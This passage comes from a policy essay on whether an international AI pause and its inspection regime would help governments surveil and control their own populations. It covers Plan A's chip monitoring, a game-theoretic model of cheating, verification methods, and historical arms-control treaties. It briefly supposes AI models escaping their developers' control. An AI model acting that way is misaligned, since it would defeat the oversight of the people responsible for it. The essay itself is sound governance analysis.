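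A government could still gain a good deal at this level. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. A tax office that can now audit only a few of the opposition's donors could use existing models to examine all of them, while leaving the ruling party's donors alone. Governments could also get more out of existing models by giving them tools or better instructions. Bullock and colleagues cite a study in which most techniques of this kind improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, often for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. At the threefold yearly rate used above, a fivefold gain is worth about a year and a half of progress (log₃ 5 ≈ 1.5).

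A pause at today's level might not keep rulers dependent on people, mainly because of armed drones. A drone that recognizes and attacks a person needs a narrow AI system and suitable hardware, and a cap on large training runs wouldn't restrict either. Drones can't run a prison or collect taxes, but a ruler might need only a few thousand of them to frighten the people of a capital city.

Stopping at the level of top experts would be riskier. Plan A would do this in the mid-2030s, and the number of AI workers would keep growing as factories made more chips and robots. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many a single company could run in 2030. They assume that it has enough chips for 10²³ operations a second and that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, for which estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. This gives between

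10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

workers, each of which could work around the clock.

Suppose a pause begins with 1 million AI workers, and the interior ministry of a country of 100 million people controls 1 percent of them, or one for every 10,000 citizens. Kokotajlo says that without a limit, the number of AI workers would double once or twice a year. In the Plan A scenario, governments hold it to one doubling a year. At that rate, the ministry would overtake East Germany's ratio of one secret police officer for every 166 people in about six years. After ten years, even if the AI workers had become no smarter, it would have one for every ten citizens.

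A pause at this level could therefore be worse for liberty than one at today's. Each year, the government would depend less on its people, who would have lost the power to withhold their labor. During a pause at today's level, the government would still need officers and taxpayers. Kokotajlo, who prefers Plan A for other reasons, accepts that shutting AI down might do even more to prevent the concentration of power. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, explores how AGI at merely human level could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but presents this as an unlikely but terrible outcome.

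Plan A includes safeguards against this outcome, such as spreading AI among many companies and letting the public see how developers train it. Governments could also limit the number of AI copies. Davidson has proposed allowing better algorithms but no growth in computing power, so that AI could not advance suddenly if an agreement broke down. That would also slow the growth of the AI workforce, unless the new algorithms let the same chips run many more workers. Kokotajlo calls the proposal very reasonable but worries that governments can destroy data centers but can't uninvent an algorithm. Davidson and colleagues would also forbid any one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and would have armies buy their AI from several independent developers. These rules would matter far more at the expert level than they do now, and would be easier to adopt before governments had an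 AI workforce to lose.

A pause that began only after one project had built superintelligence would do little to protect anyone else, because a ban on further training would stop rivals from catching up. Kokotajlo contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which are of little use to a president in a domestic political struggle. A superintelligence that obeyed the president could plan the president's campaign, find loopholes in the constitution and design weapons in secret.

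The fourth step could also be true only for a few years. Next year's models might help a newspaper more than the interior ministry, which would still need its officers. Later models might replace those officers. The newspaper would lose that early benefit during a pause of a year or two, and would lose more during a longer one. But a longer pause would also keep the ministry dependent on people who can refuse its orders.

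## What governments would gain from an agreement and its inspections

Governments would negotiate an international pause, and their own officials would carry it out. Its limits on the AI they use at home would therefore depend on what each government wanted from the others and what it would give up in return.

### What states would trade

A government usually gives up a capability in a treaty to make its rivals give up theirs. It has a reason to accept a limit if

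benefit from the rival's restraint > cost of its own restraint

Limits on frontier training could benefit both governments. The United States would be safer if China stopped building a model that might break into American military networks or escape its developers' control, and in return it might stop its own companies from building one. Limits on police AI would almost certainly not benefit either government. If China took down the cameras in Chengdu, nobody in Washington would be safer, but the Chinese government would lose something it values. China would gain just as little if American police stopped matching faces. An exemption for internal security is therefore one of the easiest concessions for the two sides to make to each other.

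Governments might agree to a ban on new open-weight models more easily than to any other limit. Each government would worry less about foreign hackers using these models, and its domestic critics would have fewer tools that it couldn't take away. It could even gain more than it lost from its own restraint.

A rival would object to an exemption that let a security service hide forbidden training. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers, although their rivals would need to know that those sites held no large hidden supply of chips. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.) A government therefore has good reason to insist on inspecting a rival's data centers, but little reason to care how the rival uses finished models there.

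A government might want limits on surveillance that crosses borders, such as foreign spying on its citizens or exports of surveillance equipment that give a rival influence over other countries. Those limits would do little to protect people from surveillance by their own government.

China's leaders may value the exemption more than most. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party sees AI as a way to manage social stability and strengthen the state. Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposed their research and weakened the Party. If so, a pause that exempted domestic systems would suit them fairly well.

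The harder bargaining would be over the lead in AI. *Introducing Plan A* expects China to agree to joint regulation because it shares American worries about the speed of change and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman replies that Washington would be least likely to grant the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Both governments could accept an exemption for their police long before they settled the question of the lead.

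### The talks of September and November 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The two sides described the result differently, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

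Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Joint guardrails might eventually mean limits that each side could check, but either government could claim that it already follows the principle of human control.

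The reported subjects were dangers that each government faces from the other or from AI itself, such as an accident or an automated attack. None concerns domestic surveillance. The leaders may have discussed it privately, but neither had an obvious reason to raise it. A promise of human control would not restrain the police either, since an officer who makes arrests from a list that software compiled would satisfy it. The talks produced no draft treaty, so they are only weak evidence of what one would contain.

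### How a pause preserves shares of control

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simple economic model to explain why two rivals might both want a pause. One country leads and the other is six months behind. Each cares about surviving and about its share of control over what follows. If both race, they end up with half the control each, in the main example. If both pause, neither gains on the other, so each keeps its half and the risk of catastrophe falls. The payoff to each country is

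chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of survival + share of control × value of control) − costs

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of control at 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in a pause and 40 percent in a race, and the costs are 0.2 and 0.8. That gives

pause: 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

race: 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0

The two countries' shares add up to one, leaving nothing for anybody else. This simplification may be close to how two superpowers would see it. A pause on these terms would preserve both the balance between them and their joint advantage over the rest of the world.

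Each country would still be tempted to cheat. A country that secretly built stronger AI while the other waited would get all the control, for a payoff of 3.2. Monitoring can deter this even if it is unlikely to detect it. In the example, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheating before it succeeds is enough, but even that becomes harder to achieve as the pause continues. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen AI models. Compute doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

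As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, until it costs more than the pause is worth. The shortest catch-up time at which both countries would still pay is

(monitoring cost ÷ gain from pausing) × ln(gain from cheating ÷ gain from pausing)

where both gains are measured against a race. With Gan's monitoring cost of 27, this is

(27 ÷ 1.5) × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below that level in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Gan stresses that these dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and control.

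Similar rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the start, so at the baseline cost the two could not agree at all. So a clear lead makes a pause easier to keep, up to a point. If the leader expected a race to give it 55 percent of the control, the follower would gain less from pausing and the last date would come earlier, at month 10.8. Slower growth in compute would help, which is one argument for the limits on chip production in the MIRI draft.

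The model treats each country as a single actor, but it can be extended to include each government's domestic interests. Suppose stronger AI would help both governments' domestic opponents, and each government counted this as a loss of 0.1 whenever it built such AI. The gain from pausing would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to about month 26. If stronger AI instead helped both governments control their people, and each counted this as a gain of 0.1, the last date would move to about month 12. So the governments that would keep a pause longest may be those that expect stronger AI to threaten them at home, and a pause would entrench those same governments.

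### What Plan A's inspectors would see

Plan A has the most detailed monitoring scheme of any proposal. The few companies that design and make AI chips would first register with their government, accept inspectors from both countries and sell only to licensed customers, who would need permission to resell. Investigators would use sales records to trace the chips already in use, and Plan A estimates that they would find 98.5 percent. Owners would then move their chips into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors could inspect.

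The operators of those data centers would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. No other country would have that power, even over chips on its own soil. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

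The measures described so far would give a government a lot of information about AI companies and very little about anyone else. People wouldn't need a license for a laptop or phone. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. It suggests considering a tax on consumer chips, or a redesign of them, only if production were heading for about twice today's level.

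Alexander compares these rules to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, inspectors check their security, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and few people would call the result a dystopia. Alexander expects Plan A to put the chip industry at about the 95th percentile of American industries for tiresome regulation, without much effect on freedom.

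This is a good comparison for chip factories. It is less reassuring about the people who use the chips, because the prescription database records what individual patients take, and the equivalent for AI would be a record of what people ask their chatbots. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that drug investigators could get records from Oregon's database with a subpoena, although state law required a court order.

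*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique by the blogger 1a3orn, warns mainly that Plan A's inspections would let governments monitor companies and political opponents. Under Plan A, nearly all inference would take place in monitored data centers. Optical taps on the cables would let governments read the traffic as plain text. Plan A also predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, so a government reading the traffic could follow a company's product designs and an opposition party's election strategy as they took shape.

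Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, which means that an AI company doesn't store its users' questions or the answers. 1a3orn reports that the plan caps the worldwide computing power of such services, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the power of a single H100 chip). Consumer services that keep no data could use 100,000, and services with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means keeping a random sample, could use 100 million. Services that keep data could use 100 billion. If all three caps were reached, services that reliably kept nothing would have one millionth of the total.

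Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures in his reply, and the largest is plausible given that the scenario itself limits the United States to 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Even the smallest cap would allow a lot of casual conversation. At a tenth of their top speed, 100,000 H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model could process about 4.3 billion messages of 1,000 tokens a day, or one for every two people in the world. But they would support only about 430,000 AI agents using 10 million tokens a day each, so most businesses and campaigns that relied on agents would have to use services that keep data.

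### The dispute of July 2026

Besides surveillance, 1a3orn had two objections to Plan A as a deal between states. One was that it gives no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a joint ban. Under the plan, a practice is generally banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. 1a3orn thinks an agreement should limit such contests of strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one. For a small country, though, a rule weighted by clout would mostly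 formalize the advantage the strongest states already have.

The other objection was that China might not want the deal. 1a3orn put the American lead at perhaps eight months, was not certain it would grow, and noted that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's motive but said it would strengthen America's, since the side that is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement.

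On surveillance, Kokotajlo argued that the alternatives to Plan A were worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarizes them: under Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals, under Plan C it uses up its lead by working on safety, and under Plan D everyone races. Kokotajlo thought only Plan S, the shutdown, could plausibly be considered less frightening than Plan A. He also conceded that Plan A would still work if it dropped the ban on new open-weight models and let a much larger share of inference run without storing data. If he is right, governments don't need to keep everyone's conversations to enforce the deal, and a government that kept them would be doing so for other reasons.

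The commenter Thane thinks that whoever carries out a plan will always choose the version that gives them more power. Thane therefore doubted that governments would accept Plan A's privacy rules, and asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than the same plan without zero data retention. The test for treaty limits supports the same conclusion. The United States would lose almost nothing if China read its own citizens' chats, so it would have no reason to insist on the privacy rules, and the Chinese government would have a reason to drop them.

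One reply was that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far better than a single dictator. Thane's argument also implies that no government would ever have accepted an independent court or a secret ballot, yet many have, usually because someone else was strong enough to insist. The argument is most convincing for countries where nobody is strong enough to do so. Thane allowed that voters could insist on such limits by screening politicians strictly, but was very pessimistic that Americans would.

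Other commenters asked whether Plan A would change much, since the American government can already, in theory, access conversations with any model that runs on a company's servers. If companies in several countries had similar AI, they might compete on privacy, and European governments that wanted to protect their own secrets might audit one another. 1a3orn answered that open-weight models let medium-sized companies keep data on their own machines. As with encryption, everyone benefits when this option is available, because the people who use it don't stand out as suspects. But 1a3orn thought open-weight models were unlikely to remain available with or without Plan A, which makes their loss a weaker argument against Plan A in particular.

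At present, officials who want someone's chats have to get them from a company, which can demand a legal reason and challenge it in court. With access to the hardware, they could get the chats without going through the company. Alexander points out that companies already watch their users. For example, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Before the killings, about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. With direct access, the police would not have depended on that decision. Such access might have saved lives in this case, but it could also expose a dissident.

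One proposal would give governments more exclusive knowledge than Plan A would. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, a commenter suggested letting only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, with Chinese officials constantly present in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. The public could not object because it would not know about the discovery.

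### Checking compute without reading messages

Several methods that don't show inspectors what a data center's users write can help establish that it isn't training a large model. The assessments below come mostly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The assessment of signed hashes draws on Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

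| Method | What inspectors learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and security cameras | How many chips there are, and where | Usable now, if the state lets inspectors in |
| Limits on data connections | How much data enters and leaves a group of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Probably needs chips that better resist tampering |
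| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing what its owner declared | One design could take under two years to build and test |
| Signed hashes of network traffic | Fingerprints of the data, with a few records checked later | Open engineering problems; needs demonstrations |
| Power measurements | How much electricity the chips use | Probably unreliable if a state is trying to cheat |

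Limits on data connections, which the MIRI draft also provides for, would slow the updates that groups of chips exchange during training. Suppose inspectors restrict each group to 10 megabytes a second. An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours, while a 1,000-token reply to a user would take less than a thousandth of a second. The inspectors wouldn't have to read either. The weakness is that engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold, each would take 17 minutes. The limits could also obstruct permitted services that produce video.

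Signed hashes would let inspectors check more. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing one word of the data changes the code, but nobody can practically work backward from the code to the words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes devices that would hash everything entering and leaving a data center. An inspector could later pick some records at random and have a secure facility check them, and the facility would report only whether they complied. If 1 percent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

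1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the inspector receives only hashes, while the operator stores the readable data for as long as the checks require. This design protects users from a foreign inspector much better than from their own government. A Chinese inspector would learn almost nothing about American users, but the American government could order the operator to hand over the stored data, which the agreement would have given the operator a reason to keep. The operator could not offer zero data retention for any traffic that inspectors might still want to check.

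Estimates of when such systems could be ready vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI development in data centers appears possible within a few years of serious effort, with new hardware and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. Alexander says Plan A's technology would take one to two years. Friedman points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

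Until the less intrusive systems are ready, governments could allow more access instead. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification partly because physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Peter Barnett writes that if states didn't trust chip monitoring, they might show each other everything their chips were running, or shut the chips down and let rivals confirm they were off. A hurried agreement would therefore probably expose more private data than one that governments had spent several years preparing for.

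But waiting also puts privacy at risk. The MIRI draft's case for leaving inference alone would fail if companies meanwhile trained models that were dangerous merely to run. Peter Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Governments would then have a reason to inspect companies and universities that a ban on large training runs could have left alone.

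## Arms control that preserved the advantage of strong states

Strong states have often signed arms control agreements that left them ahead of weaker ones. The fifth step of the claim is that a pause would last long enough to matter. For the lead of some countries over others, the best evidence on this step is how long those agreements lasted. A few have lasted more than fifty years. Others ended when a dissatisfied member was strong enough to leave, and some required the stronger side to give up more than the weaker.

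| Agreement | What it limited | What stayed free | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels Act, 1890 | Imports of modern guns into most of Africa | Colonial forces' weapons; old flintlocks | Largely replaced in 1919 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers, in fixed ratios | Numbers of smaller warships; aircraft | Until the end of 1936 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | In force since 1963 |
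| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Nuclear weapons for all but five members | Those five arsenals; nuclear power | In force since 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons for every member | Defensive and medical research | In force since 1975 |
| SALT missile freeze, 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Warheads per missile; bombers | Five years, then informally |
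| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles at sea and on aircraft; other countries' missiles | Until 2019 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Computer simulation | Never entered into force |

### Guns in Africa

The Brussels Act was a treaty against the slave trade. Its seventeen signatories included the United States, Persia, the Ottoman Empire and Zanzibar as well as Europe's colonial powers. The official American text, the *General Act for the Repression of the African Slave Trade*, commits them to ending the traffic in slaves and protecting Africa's "aboriginal population". Article I lists seven ways to do this. Six are things colonial governments would build or send: administrations, fortified stations, roads and railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops. The seventh is to restrict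 imports of firearms, "at least of those of modern pattern".

The English text in The Gazette, Britain's official journal, bans these imports between latitudes 20° north and 22° south, including islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. Colonial governments could authorize exceptions to arm their own troops and the settlers they trusted. They could also let Africans buy smoothbore flintlocks, which European armies had given up about half a century earlier. A trained soldier could fire a flintlock two or three times a minute, while a Maxim gun, which colonial forces used in the 1890s, fired about 500 rounds a minute.

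Guns did help slave raiders, so the humanitarian purpose was more than a pretext. But the ban also served "joint imperial interests" during the scramble for African territory, according to *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm, 2021), which traces the ban partly to a naval blockade of East Africa shortly before the conference. According to *Zoning Control* (2022), colonial governments needed the Act as a counterpart to the Berlin Act of 1885, which had set rules for claiming African coasts.

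The controls also became stricter. A 1908 protocol in the treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) suspended all imports of guns, including flintlocks, and powder for "natives" in part of the region for four years. By then most of the people it affected were colonial subjects, so what had been an advantage over foreign societies was now an advantage over a governed population.

The ban did not stop all imports, however. Ethiopia, which lay inside the zone, imported tens of thousands of modern rifles, partly through a French-held port, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. *Merchandise of Power*, a German Historical Institute London research project on the East African arms trade, also studies how open and covert resistance undermined the colonial controls. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to conquest, since the Europeans also had railways, steamships and far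 more money.

### Battleships in fixed ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for Britain, the United States, and Japan was therefore 5:5:3. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed ratios based on the existing fleets, including ships under construction, so the treaty explicitly froze the existing order. Saving money was at least as important a motive as preserving that order.

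Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent. In return for Japan's acceptance of that limit, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan.

It isn't clear that the treaty held Japan back. The United States gave up most of a program of sixteen new capital ships, and its economy was several times the size of Japan's, so an unrestricted race might have left Japan with much less than 60 percent. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the ratio largely for this reason. Other officers saw it as a humiliation, and they eventually prevailed. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later.

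The ranking, which Japan resented as the third-strongest naval power, therefore lasted about thirteen years. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) is pessimistic mainly because of this kind of resentment. It argues that the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the order that stability protects. This argument explains why Japan left the agreement better than why it joined.

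### Nuclear tests

In 1963, after fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. The Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in all, most of them underground after the treaty.

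States that already had nuclear weapons could thus keep improving them. Newcomers faced an extra expense but could overcome it, as India did in 1974 when it carried out its first test underground, in compliance with the treaty. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Arms control was partly meant to hold back newcomers. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might have led to war between them. In 1963 the obvious challenger was China, and President Kennedy hoped that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would hamper its bomb program, but China tested its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

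The comprehensive test ban of 1996 would favor experienced states more clearly. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out about 1,750 of the world's roughly 2,050 tests, and their scientists could check computer simulations of aging warheads against the results. A newcomer would have to trust a design it had never tested. The lack of testing matters most for compact or very powerful weapons, because a crude bomb may not need a test; the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested its design.

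India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, objecting that the nuclear states could keep improving their weapons without test explosions. Although the treaty favored the United States on paper, the Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents feared that the American arsenal would become unreliable. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries ratify it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing.

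### Two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of a lasting advantage. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which only five countries had done. Every other member promises not to acquire such weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear facilities. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended, and all five states still have nuclear weapons.

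The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* attributes this to American power after the Soviet collapse, which let the United States "entrench a regime that was widely considered unjust". The episode suggests that the sunset clauses Carlsmith recommends for an AI regime may not stop strong states from making it permanent. Members without nuclear weapons could have demanded firmer promises on disarmament in exchange for an extension, but they accepted a set of principles and regular reviews, and gave up the power to let the treaty lapse.

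Two superpowers that agreed on little else managed to impose this arrangement on most of the world. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains how, by combining the idea of a cartel with that of a bargain. Some countries will give up the bomb only under coercion, and the superpowers can coerce them only if they collude, since a country under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other. But coercion is expensive. Most countries therefore have to comply voluntarily, because they get something in return. In simplified form, the arrangement is affordable if

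number of holdouts × cost of coercing each ≤ value of stopping the spread

Suppose the superpowers gain 60 units of benefit from stopping the spread and lose 3 for each country they coerce. They can then coerce up to 20 countries before their losses exceed the gain. If there are 180 other countries, at least 160 must comply without coercion.

Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience with proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. France, for example, left NATO's military command in 1966, a few years after building its own bomb. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, based on records of the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. If they are right, the treaty itself helped preserve the nuclear states' advantage.

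Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) recount in *The End of Inhibition?* how the United States has coerced allies as well as adversaries out of acquiring nuclear weapons, though they argue that its policy is becoming less effective. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, warns that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime depends on.

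### Agreements that cost the strong more

The Biological Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on every member. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. A skeptic could say that the ban too preserved the advantage of strong states, since germ weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones and might have helped weaker states threaten stronger ones. The biologist Matthew Meselson made roughly that argument to American officials at the time. The convention has lasted, but it has no inspections to prevent cheating like the Soviet program that Carlsmith cites.

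Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union, which had more missiles, destroyed 1,846 of them, and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty bound only the two superpowers and, later, the Soviet Union's successor states, so China could legally build the missiles they had given up, and it built a large force of them. The United States cited this, along with Russian violations, when it left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement that limited only the leading countries would similarly give others time to catch up.

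The 1972 missile freeze came out of SALT, the first American-Soviet talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Americans accepted this partly because they led in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the freeze didn't restrict. By replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with a model that carried three, they went from 550 warheads to

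550 × 3 = 1,650

without adding a launcher. But the Soviet Union soon mastered the technique, and its missiles were larger and could carry more. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. The exemption that favored the United States had lasted only a few years before it began to help its rival.

The aims of these agreements are hard to separate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the main reasons for negotiating, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses and accompanied the freeze. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build more defenses. It is easier for a strong state than for a weak one to abandon an agreement that no longer suits it.

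The Brussels Act, the Washington treaty and the NPT, taken alone, suggest that arms control entrenches the powerful, while the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty suggest the reverse. Eight famous cases can't establish how often either happens. Signed treaties are also an unrepresentative sample of proposed limits. Suppose 50 of 100 proposals favor strong states, and those states accept 20 of those 50 but only 5 of the others. Then 80 percent of the resulting treaties would favor strong states, even though only half the proposals did.

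This bias is still partly informative for predicting the effects of an AI pause. A pause could take effect worldwide only if the United States and China accepted it, so it would have undergone the same selection. Researchers' published drafts have not, and they may well be fairer to weaker states than any agreement the two governments would sign.

### Why states seldom agree

Most attempts to limit weapons fail. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the country under inspection. They model a state that could arm secretly and a rival that watches it and rewards it for complying. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state will comply if

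(s + d × (1 − s)) × reward ≥ s × gain − cost

where s is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period and d is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. A successful program becomes known anyway, so the cheater loses the reward in either case.

Suppose the reward is worth 2, a successful program would gain 10, and trying costs 0.2. If the program's chance of success, s, is 10 percent, the rival needs about a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If s doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the rival needs an almost 88 percent chance. Better algorithms could raise s during an AI pause by making a small secret project more likely to succeed.

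An arms agreement can do without inspections if spies and satellites can detect cheating often enough. Battleships met this condition in 1922 because they took years to build in open yards, where other countries could count them. Aircraft factories didn't, because they could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, and the talks on those forces failed. It refused partly because inspections would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

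Iraq shows how a ruler's fear of domestic opponents can prevent a deal. The country had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he mainly feared being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping people who wanted to remove him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An autocrat might refuse inspections of AI for the same reason, even if the pause would otherwise strengthen his position.

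Secrecy is easier to reconcile with inspection when designers plan for it. During the first round of the INF talks, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much less access. At a Soviet plant that also made permitted missiles, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing its design.

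Whether such a compromise is possible depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by how easily their military and civilian versions can be told apart, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, inspections must be closer, and inspecting a widely used technology reveals more secrets.

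| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| Military version hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But an inspector who sees the whole plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that the IAEA's Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet it also saw a benefit in proving to Moscow that it had no bomb. When a technology has many uses, inspectors can't examine it without learning about a country's other capabilities, and Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies and found only one agreement in that zone, the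 Biological Weapons Convention, which has the verification problems they would predict.

The researchers tried to cover every technology that states have used as weapons in modern times, which avoids the problem of picking famous treaties. But the dead zone contains only five technologies, and the same researchers both proposed the theory and classified the technologies. They put AI in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

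### How far the comparison with AI holds

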